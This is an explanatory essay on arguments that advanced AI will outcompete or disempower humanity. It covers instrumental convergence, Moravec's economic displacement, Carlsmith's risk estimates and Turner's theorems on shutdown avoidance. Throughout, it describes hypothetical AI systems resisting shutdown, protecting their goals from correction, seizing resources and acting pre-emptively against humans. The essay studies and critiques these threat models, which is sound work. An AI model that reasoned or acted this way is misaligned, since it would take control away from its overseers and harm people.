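# Will Advanced AI Inevitably Outcompete Humanity? The Arguments from Instrumental Convergence and Economic Competition

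## What it means to say that AI will outcompete humanity

AI would outcompete humanity if it ended up with the resources, income or influence that humans would otherwise hold, whether by force, trade or selection. Writers have predicted since the nineteenth century that machines would one day replace humans as the dominant power on Earth. Most of the case for this now rests on two arguments. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, capable AI systems with almost any goal will gather resources and power, leaving humans with less. According to the argument from economic competition, AI systems that work better and more cheaply than people will crowd them out of the economy, whether or not any system seeks power.

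In both arguments, humanity ends up disempowered, meaning it loses the ability to steer its own future. People might all die in the process, or they might live on with no say in what happens. This does not require a single dominant machine. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) compares the human position with that of chimpanzees today, who are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world.

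### Goals, intelligence and misalignment

An agent, loosely, is anything that uses a model of the world to pursue objectives. Someone who wants to be in New York on Tuesday buys a plane ticket, checks the departure time and sets an alarm. Being in New York may be a final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake. Having a ticket is an instrumental goal, which the agent wants only because it helps them get there.

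Theorists often model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, which picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$. Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given that action, and $U(o)$ is the value the agent puts on that outcome. Suppose an AI system's only final goal is to prove a certain theorem, and it has a 30% chance of finding the proof on the computers it has. It could first try to raise money for more computers. This carries a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise raises its chance of finding the proof to 60%, for an overall chance of 54%. The system therefore tries to raise the money, though it puts no value on money itself. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that this sort of reasoning leads agents with very different final goals to adopt the same instrumental goals.

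The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at finding means to ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to see winning as a nobler goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense, but object that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a broader kind that includes reflecting on its own goals and revising them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Their reply seems fair, but the thesis only concerns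 which combinations are possible in principle. As Carlsmith notes, intelligence and decent goals could still be strongly correlated in practice.

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. Even a minor flaw can meet this definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but not a cause for concern. An argument that AI will disempower humanity requires much worse misalignment, such as a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of doing so.

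### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the outcome inevitable may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Unavoidable building:** someone will build such AI whatever anyone else does.
- **Certain loss:** if someone builds it, humans lose.
- **Probable loss:** humans will more likely than not lose, or at least the chance is too high to ignore.

The argument that advanced AI will inevitably be built rests on incentives. A speaker in the panel discussion *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, on organism.earth, put the possibility of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero", because a firm that slightly improves one process grows at the expense of its rivals. Someone could accept this argument and still expect the machines to be harmless.

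The claim that humanity would certainly lose to advanced AI is conditional, so a person can hold it while believing that nobody will ever build such AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, starts from two assumptions: humanity develops AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and nobody makes any further special effort to reduce the danger. It includes the second assumption because it is meant to help people decide whether to make that effort. Writers who call catastrophe the "default" outcome usually mean it in this conditional sense, so the outcome can be changed. AI Impacts rates its own argument as suggestive but not watertight, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured: how many AI systems have bad goals, how far those goals are from human ones, and how large an advantage the systems have.

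Most academic work on the subject argues that humanity will probably lose to AI, not that it inevitably will. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that this outcome is plausible, not to prove it, and report little agreement on how likely it is.

The distinction affects what people should do. If advanced AI is certain to outcompete humanity once built, there is an overwhelming reason not to build it, unless building it is unavoidable, in which case there is nothing left to decide.

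### From Butler to Moravec

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, conflated these claims as early as June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch published under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were evolving too and were "gaining ground on us every day" (quoted in Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*). He claimed that no philosophic mind could doubt that they would one day hold supremacy. Yet he also called for immediate war to the death against them, which makes sense only if their supremacy could still be prevented. He reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

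Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had *Erewhon* in mind in a 1951 talk. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long, and Information Age quotes his conclusion that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

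Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought a market into the argument in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In his account, cheap, capable robots displace human labour so broadly that the working day would have to shrink to practically nothing to keep everyone usefully employed. People turn to serving and amusing one another while robots run the farms and factories. But a service economy depends on people in those primary industries spending their pay on services, and robots do not buy services. Money therefore accumulates in the automated industries and stops flowing back to service workers. In the extreme case, the warehouses are full of goods that nobody can afford.

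Moravec saw that this left out the owners. A firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but its shareholders keep their stake until they sell. They would go on collecting and spending dividends, living off robots much as feudal lords lived off serfs. He doubted that a voting majority would accept this. He expected them to tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

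Moravec put the danger more starkly in his book *Robot* (1999), in a passage that *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made famous. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because their metabolisms, nervous systems and means of reproduction were slightly better. In a completely free market, he argued, robots would do the same to humans. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving their prices beyond human reach. Without bearing humans any ill will, the robots would outbid them, and people who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence".

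Prices collapse in the 1993 version and soar in the 1999 version, but both could happen if manufactured goods get cheaper while the inputs that nobody can manufacture get more expensive. A person might then own many gadgets but have nowhere to grow food. How bad things get depends on how much of the cost of staying alive comes from land and energy.

Moravec also argued that governments could slow this process. Real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, and they could use those taxes to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He expected voters to build an elaborate body of corporate law into the software controlling the robot companies. He also warned that excessive taxes would drive the companies out of a community, and that companies with enough understanding of human psychology to sell to anyone could also steer people, as adults steer toddlers.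 Still, the possibility of taxation and regulation makes the conclusion depend on politics. The comparison with marsupials does not address this, because they had no way to tax or regulate their competitors.

Hans Moravec was more certain that intelligent machines would arrive than that they would displace humanity. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, describes intelligent machines as a "near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because every step towards them rewards whoever takes it. It says only that the robots *could* displace humans from existence, and rather quickly. This did not alarm Moravec much, since he thought of the machines as humanity's children.

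### The economic argument in five premises

With Moravec's owners, voters and rising prices all in view, the economic argument runs as follows.

1. AI labour, meaning work by AI systems or robots that could replace human work hour for hour, becomes able to do nearly every job.
2. It becomes cheaper than human labour, and the firms and countries that use it gain on those that do not.
3. What people can earn by working falls below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can live, because pay drops or because machines bid up the price of necessities.
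4. Income from ownership, taxes and public payments does not make up the difference, or does so only for a time.
5. People whose work nobody needs, and who have lost their income, also lose their influence over the future.

The first premise is a forecast about technology, the next two are about economics, and the last two are about politics. Neither economic premise follows from the first alone, because a worker who is worse than a machine at everything may still find paid work, depending on what else the machine could be doing. Dan Hendrycks later widened the second premise from markets to natural selection among AI systems. Moravec gave no probabilities for any of these premises, and his brake directly contradicts the fourth, at least while the brake holds.

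### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises of the power-seeking argument, which concerns what he calls APS systems. Such a system has *advanced* capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out *plans* based on a model of the world. It is also *strategically* aware, meaning that its model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would do for it. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises hold, and the last column gives their running product.

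| By 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
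| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures still realistically open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought it very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expected testing, regulation and fear of liability to weed out many of the bad ones. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the defeat of the whole species, and that people would have time to react before the damage grew that large.

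He asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. Multiplying low guesses for each premise gave about 1%, and multiplying high guesses gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe before 2070, since one could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without restating his probabilities for the six premises.

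The 5% estimate mixes two of the meanings of "inevitable", because the first premise is about whether anyone can build such systems by a certain date. For readers who already accept that premise, the remaining figures give about 8%. If they also accept the second and third premises, the estimate rises to about 25%. Even with these generous assumptions, Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a serious risk but not a near-certainty.

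### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Superintelligence here means AI that beats humans at almost every mental task. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this training produces drives that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence acting on such drives would put the matter and energy that keep people alive to other uses. Humans would lose the contest, and nobody could learn from the first failure because it would kill everyone.

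Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity is certain, or nearly certain, to lose if advanced AI is built, but they reject the claim that building it is unavoidable. Their book ends with a call for an international halt, which would be pointless if no halt could work.

Their estimate is higher than Carlsmith's partly because it assumes a superintelligence, which is a much stronger opponent than an APS system. An APS system need only beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and Carlsmith warned against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable". But most of the gap is probably real disagreement. Premises three to six would have to average about 99% each to give a combined probability of 95%, and Carlsmith assigned them 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%.

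Soares objects to the multiplication itself. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as a chain in which every link has to hold, when it may be more natural to think of many separate routes to catastrophe. Eli adds that Carlsmith's report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice of framing can change the estimate greatly. If survival needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 70% chance, humanity survives 17% of the time. Carlsmith knew that long chains of premises can lower an estimate, and he tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence. Neither way of multiplying can show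 whether safety or disaster is the default outcome. That requires an account of what goals AI systems will have and what they will be able to do.

Critics have disputed almost every premise in the table. Some doubt that anyone can build machines this capable by 2070. Others reject the sixth premise, arguing that a future without humans need not be worse. Thorstad challenges the third and fourth because the leading defences of both rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for so many goals that it is hard to find a useful AI system with no reason to seek it. If he is right that those defences fail, Carlsmith's 5% estimate loses much of its support, and estimates near certainty lose considerably more.

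## Why almost any goal seems to call for survival and resources

The instrumental convergence thesis goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he started from microeconomic theory and asked how an efficient goal-directed system would behave whatever its main goal was. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), he concluded that such a system would improve itself, preserve its goals, protect itself, acquire resources and behave as a rational economic agent.

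Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear without anyone programming them in, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. A system can't work towards its goal once it has been destroyed or switched off, so if it reasons well about its goal, it has a reason to keep running. Some critics complained that words like "drive", "want" and "try" made machines sound like people. According to *Instrumental succession*, Nick Bostrom had a similar reason for restating the drives as instrumental values in his article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

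### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom's list consists of self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. A common illustration is his paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom chose this goal to show that an AI can be dangerous without malice, and he doesn't predict that anyone will build one.

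The paperclip maximiser will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, even if it puts no value on its own existence. The same is true of any goal that an agent could still advance tomorrow. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an exception, an agent whose only goal is to end its own life and which can do so now. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that for many goals the case for survival follows from the goal itself, without a general theory of convergence. If the goal takes time, an agent that is shut down early achieves less of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people might also build self-preservation into an AI deliberately, either because they would welcome humanity's replacement or, with good intentions, because they want a more human-like companion.

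Much the same reasoning applies to goal preservation. If someone rewrites the paperclip maximiser to care about stamps instead, the world will end up with fewer paperclips, which is bad by the maximiser's current goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the general version: an agent that cares only about maximising a certain utility function, and can predict that an action will alter that function, will never take the action. Gallow's counterexample is an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button restores its original goal. This agent can't press the left button even once without temporarily giving up its goal.

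More intelligence helps an agent find better plans, whether for making paperclips or for curing a disease. But Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Any time this agent spends making itself more intelligent delays the delivery.

Better technology lets an agent get more done with the same effort. But the milk-fetching agent has no time to develop it either, and for some goals new technology would be useless even with unlimited time. For example, inventing a power loom wouldn't help an agent that wants to weave a rug by hand.

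Resources are perhaps the most worrying item on the list, because people need many of the same ones. An agent can use energy directly or trade it for something else it needs. Bostrom argued that even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats. Human beings might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. But *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of someone whose goal is to belong to the middle class, a goal that great wealth would defeat.

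Gallow and Sharadin both acknowledge that these counterexamples don't refute Bostrom, because he claims only that the list holds for a wide range of goals. Some are more far-fetched than others. Hardly anyone would build an AI to press buttons that scramble its desires, but fetching milk is the sort of errand people would give one. How much the exceptions matter depends on how common they are among the goals AI systems will actually have. Some researchers have tried to make "a wide range" precise by proving theorems about most goals or about goals drawn at random.

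### From useful to pursued

Bostrom defines convergent instrumental values as things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He adds that they are therefore "likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. His definition thus includes an inference from what would help an agent to what it will do.

Gallow denies that the inference is valid. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get, and he might well fail. To predict whether an agent will seek something, we have to know what seeking it would require, how likely it is to work, and what else the agent could be doing.

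For example, more computers would raise the chance of success of the theorem-proving system from the previous section from 30% to 60%. If trying to raise the money for them carries a probability $r$ of losing everything, the system should try only when $(1-r)\times 60\%$ is greater than $30\%$, that is, when $r$ is below 50%. At a risk of 60%, trying would give it only a 24% chance of success, so it should not try, even though more computers would be just as useful as before.

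People often blur this distinction by saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire power. Gallow notes that this could mean either that power would be useful to the AI if it had it, or that seeking power would be rational for the AI. Showing that power would be useful is easier, but any forecast of what AI will do depends on whether seeking it would be rational.

Some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, it is useful by definition. Gallow replies that birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will hoard them. If power means having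 more options, the claim is no longer trivial, but it is less clearly true, because more options take longer to consider and having more than others can cause resentment.

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
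- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Thorstad illustrates the differences with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to get paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to gain total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

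The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because without it there is no reason to accept Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Yet many statements of instrumental convergence, including the one by Bales and colleagues, assert only Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit would not be enough either, since an AI that buys extra computing time with its user's permission is seeking resources but doesn't threaten anyone.

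Thorstad's example works because people want more than one thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that staying alive may help an agent achieve one of its goals but not its goals taken together, depending on what they are and how much weight each has. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually assume a single overriding goal. It argues that an agent that cared only about paperclips would be confined to a very small niche, because intelligence needs many values to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world.

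But having many goals doesn't protect anyone unless some of those goals involve people. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about the rule of law, not because he has many goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence with perhaps ten million strange preferences, none of which it could best satisfy by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. Such an agent could have as many values as a person and still have no reason to avoid harming people. The disagreement is therefore more about whether an AI will care enough about human beings to give up something it wants than about how many goals it will have.

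### Low costs and open-ended goals

Defenders of the thesis have two ways to argue from the claim that power is useful to the claim that a superintelligence would pursue it. One is that seeking power would take a superintelligence very little effort. A person who wanted to become a billionaire would have to spend years on it, but a superintelligence might manage it in an afternoon, so Gallow's reason for not bothering wouldn't apply.

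Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligence will find the drawbacks of power small means assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. Even a short delay is a serious drawback for the milk-fetching agent, as is any large mine for an agent that hates disturbing ecosystems.

Gallow's reply is convincing for drawbacks of this kind, but less so for the risk of failure, which depends on an agent's abilities as well as its goals. If greater ability cuts the theorem-prover's risk of losing everything from 60% to 10%, raising the money becomes rational even though its goal hasn't changed. More capable agents will probably find power worth seeking in more situations. But greater ability doesn't weaken an objection to the act itself, such as Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank.

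The other reply is that many goals are open-ended, so an agent that has them never runs out of uses for resources. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, would gain from every extra tonne of steel and every planet it could mine. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence with such preferences would want to claim the stars and share them with as few other superintelligences as possible. It would therefore try to stop humans from building a competitor, and might have to act early because it couldn't control when they would build one. A coalition of superintelligences would have the same reason to keep out new members.

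*If Anyone Builds It* compares instrumental goals to refuelling. Drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. This is a good illustration of Goal Realization, and even of Goal Pursuit, but it doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because drivers take only the fuel they need and don't try to seize the supply. To show that an AI would keep acquiring resources without limit, defenders of the argument must also assume that it has open-ended goals.

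They could reply that even an agent with a limited goal has some use for extra resources, because it can always try to be more certain of success. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a superintelligence to prefer more reliable plans, whatever its goals. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips and is 99.9% sure it has made them might still build more cameras and count again. But this could raise its certainty by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a slight dislike of harming people or using up materials could be enough to stop it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has much more to gain, so only a very strong competing concern would restrain it. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for this sort of misalignment, in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

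### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is difficult to say what baseline to compare that likelihood with.

Sharadin tests three baselines on an academic called Artie. The first compares an action with doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then guarantees success, but by this baseline it can't promote Artie's goal, because it doesn't make success any more likely than doing nothing does. The second compares an action with not performing it. Suppose writing to the head of department would get Artie the job, but otherwise Artie would write to the dean, which would also work. By this baseline,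 writing to the head of department doesn't promote the goal, because Artie would get the job anyway.

The last baseline is the chance of success just before the action. Artie, now hoping for tenure, has an 88% chance of deciding to publish regularly, a 10% chance of deciding to publish sporadically, and a 2% chance of deciding never to publish. The chance of tenure under these plans is 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, so Artie's overall chance is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower this to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing.

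Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. On this view, the argument for convergence can show that almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme resources rather than none, but that is only dangerous if those are its only options. Sharadin compares this with the discovery that Brett, whatever his goals, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. That gives little cause for alarm, because Brett will rarely have to choose between the two. People could guarantee an AI a basic income so that it doesn't have to choose between extreme resources and none.

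It would be much more worrying if almost any agent did better with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Sharadin thinks this is false, because someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

Some philosophers hold instead that an action promotes a goal when it makes the world fit the goal better. On this view, if the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, counting another grain promotes it, but buying a warehouse doesn't, because the count stays the same. A defender of instrumental convergence could answer that the warehouse makes a full count more likely, but this again raises the question of what alternative to compare the purchase with.

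Expected utility theory avoids much of this difficulty, because an expected utility maximiser compares all its options and takes the best one, without needing a baseline. If the best option is to seize everything within reach, it will do that however "promote" is defined. Sharadin's more important point is that for many goals, seizing everything would not be the best option.

Sharadin accepts that a superintelligence with an open-ended goal could well be frightening, but says that Bostrom gives no reason to think most superintelligences would have one. He adds that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. For example, he would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not go after them. A bid for extreme resources is also harder than a modest one and may fail in worse ways, which gives an agent reason to be cautious, though this reason gets weaker as the agent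 gets more capable.

### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, since he thinks a superintelligence could have almost any goal. They argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by giving up its goal, because it hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and after giving it up, not achieving it is no longer a failure by the agent's own standards.

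In a discussion of the article on the online forum LessWrong, a critic simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second with no interest in the wall. She paints all day without pressing the button, and stops the next day. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never irrational. The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one.

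Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need to achieve your goal, but they make an exception when the thing is the goal itself. The critic replies that failing to take the necessary means is what makes an agent irrational, whether or not it still cares about the result when it arrives. This seems right for an agent that plans ahead, and the exception looks like an assumption that Southan and colleagues need but haven't justified.

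Another participant in the discussion puts the disagreement into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $V_t(s_t)$ be how much the agent values that state by the standards it has at that time. An agent choosing at time $t_0$ might maximise either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximises the sum on the left, as standard expected utility maximisers do, judges the whole future by the values it has now. Suppose it values paperclips and can make 10 a day for 100 days. If it lets someone turn it into a cake-maker after the first day, it will make 10 paperclips instead of 1,000, so it will resist. An agent that maximises the sum on the right judges each day by the values it will have on that day, so it has no such reason to resist.

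Southan grants much of this. He says that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. He claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and he doesn't predict what any AI will do. He also finds it plausible that real AI systems will protect their values for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. For example, developers might build systems that care about their goals the way people do.

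So even if the timing problem succeeds, it doesn't refute the other items on Bostrom's list. Nor does it give developers an easy way to build an AI that will let them correct its goals. The participant who wrote out the two sums points out that an agent maximising the sum on the right would not passively let people adjust its values. If it could, it would immediately replace them with goals that were very easy to achieve.

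## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Bostrom gave no way to measure how wide his "wide range" of final goals is, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most possible goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which usually means staying on. If Turner and colleagues are right, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the choices an agent faces. That would count against the view, held by some researchers, that people fear power-seeking AI only because they imagine machines as people.

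### States, rewards and POWER

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent takes an action that leads to a new state, either for certain or with some probability. A reward function $R$ assigns each state a number, the reward the agent gets whenever it is in that state. A goal in this model is a list of these numbers.

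The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, expresses how patient the agent is. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value of a state $s$ is the largest discounted total that any policy can be expected to earn from there:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

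where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, starting from $s_0=s$.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they draw a reward function at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and work out how well the agent could do, on average, if it pursued each goal perfectly:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

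Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off and stay in the state Off forever, or carry on to a junction. From the junction it can go to any of four end states, where it stays forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. At the junction, the best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward, $M$. This makes $V^*_R-R(s)$ equal to $\gamma M/(1-\gamma)$, so the junction's POWER is the average of $M$, which is 8 for the highest of four such draws. An agent in Off can only collect Off's own reward, which averages 5, so Off has a POWER of 5.

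These figures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If every goal in $\mathcal{D}$ rewards being off and nothing else, Off has more POWER than the junction.

### What "most" means, and the two theorems

To avoid relying on one choice of $\mathcal{D}$, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states. For example, they might swap the reward for Off with the reward for one of the end states. All the versions of a distribution that such shuffling can produce make up its orbit. (A single known reward function counts as a distribution too.) One quantity $f_1$ is at least as great as another, $f_2$, "for most" distributions if the following holds for every $\mathcal{D}$, where $\mathcal{D}'$ ranges over the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$:

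$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}': f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|\ \geq\ \big|\{\mathcal{D}': f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|$$

They compare this to a vote in which $f_1$ never loses, though it may tie. Each goal in the orbit gets one vote, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal.

The theorems also need a way to compare sets of options. Let $F(s)$ be the set of patterns of discounted visits to states that an agent can produce starting from $s$. Then $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in $F(s')$ into one in $F(s)$. For example, a right-hand room has two spots, and an agent can rest at either or walk between them. A left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can rest at only one. Relabelling the left-hand spots as right-hand ones turns everything the agent can do on the left into something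 it can do on the right, where it also has an extra option.

The two theorems are:

- **States with more options tend to have more POWER.** If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then $\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$ for every $\gamma$.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ be the probability that action $a$ is optimal in state $s$ for a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose that the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$, and that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions, or an equivalent one. Then $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$ for every $\gamma$.

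The proofs work by pairing goals. If a goal makes the left-hand room better, swapping the two rooms' rewards produces a goal that makes the right-hand room better. Different goals have different partners, so the goals that favour the left-hand room can never outnumber those that favour the right-hand room.

Few environments have such neat symmetry. In the example with the junction, the agent reaches Off one step sooner than any other end state, so the options don't match exactly. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further theorem, which they call their main result, for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent doesn't care how long it takes to arrive, and for most reward functions it will end up in the larger of two similar sets of end states. Their claim about shutdown rests on this theorem. The agent's patience matters, because an agent with a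 $\gamma$ of 0 would look only one step ahead. If the rewards for Off and the junction were drawn independently from the same distribution, it would switch off half the time, whatever lay beyond the junction.

### One way to stop, four ways to carry on

Suppose the rewards for the five end states, including Off, are 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Of the 120 ways to assign these rewards to the states, 24 give Off the 9, so a patient agent switches off in those cases and carries on in the other 96. If we instead draw the five rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so switching off is best 20% of the time.

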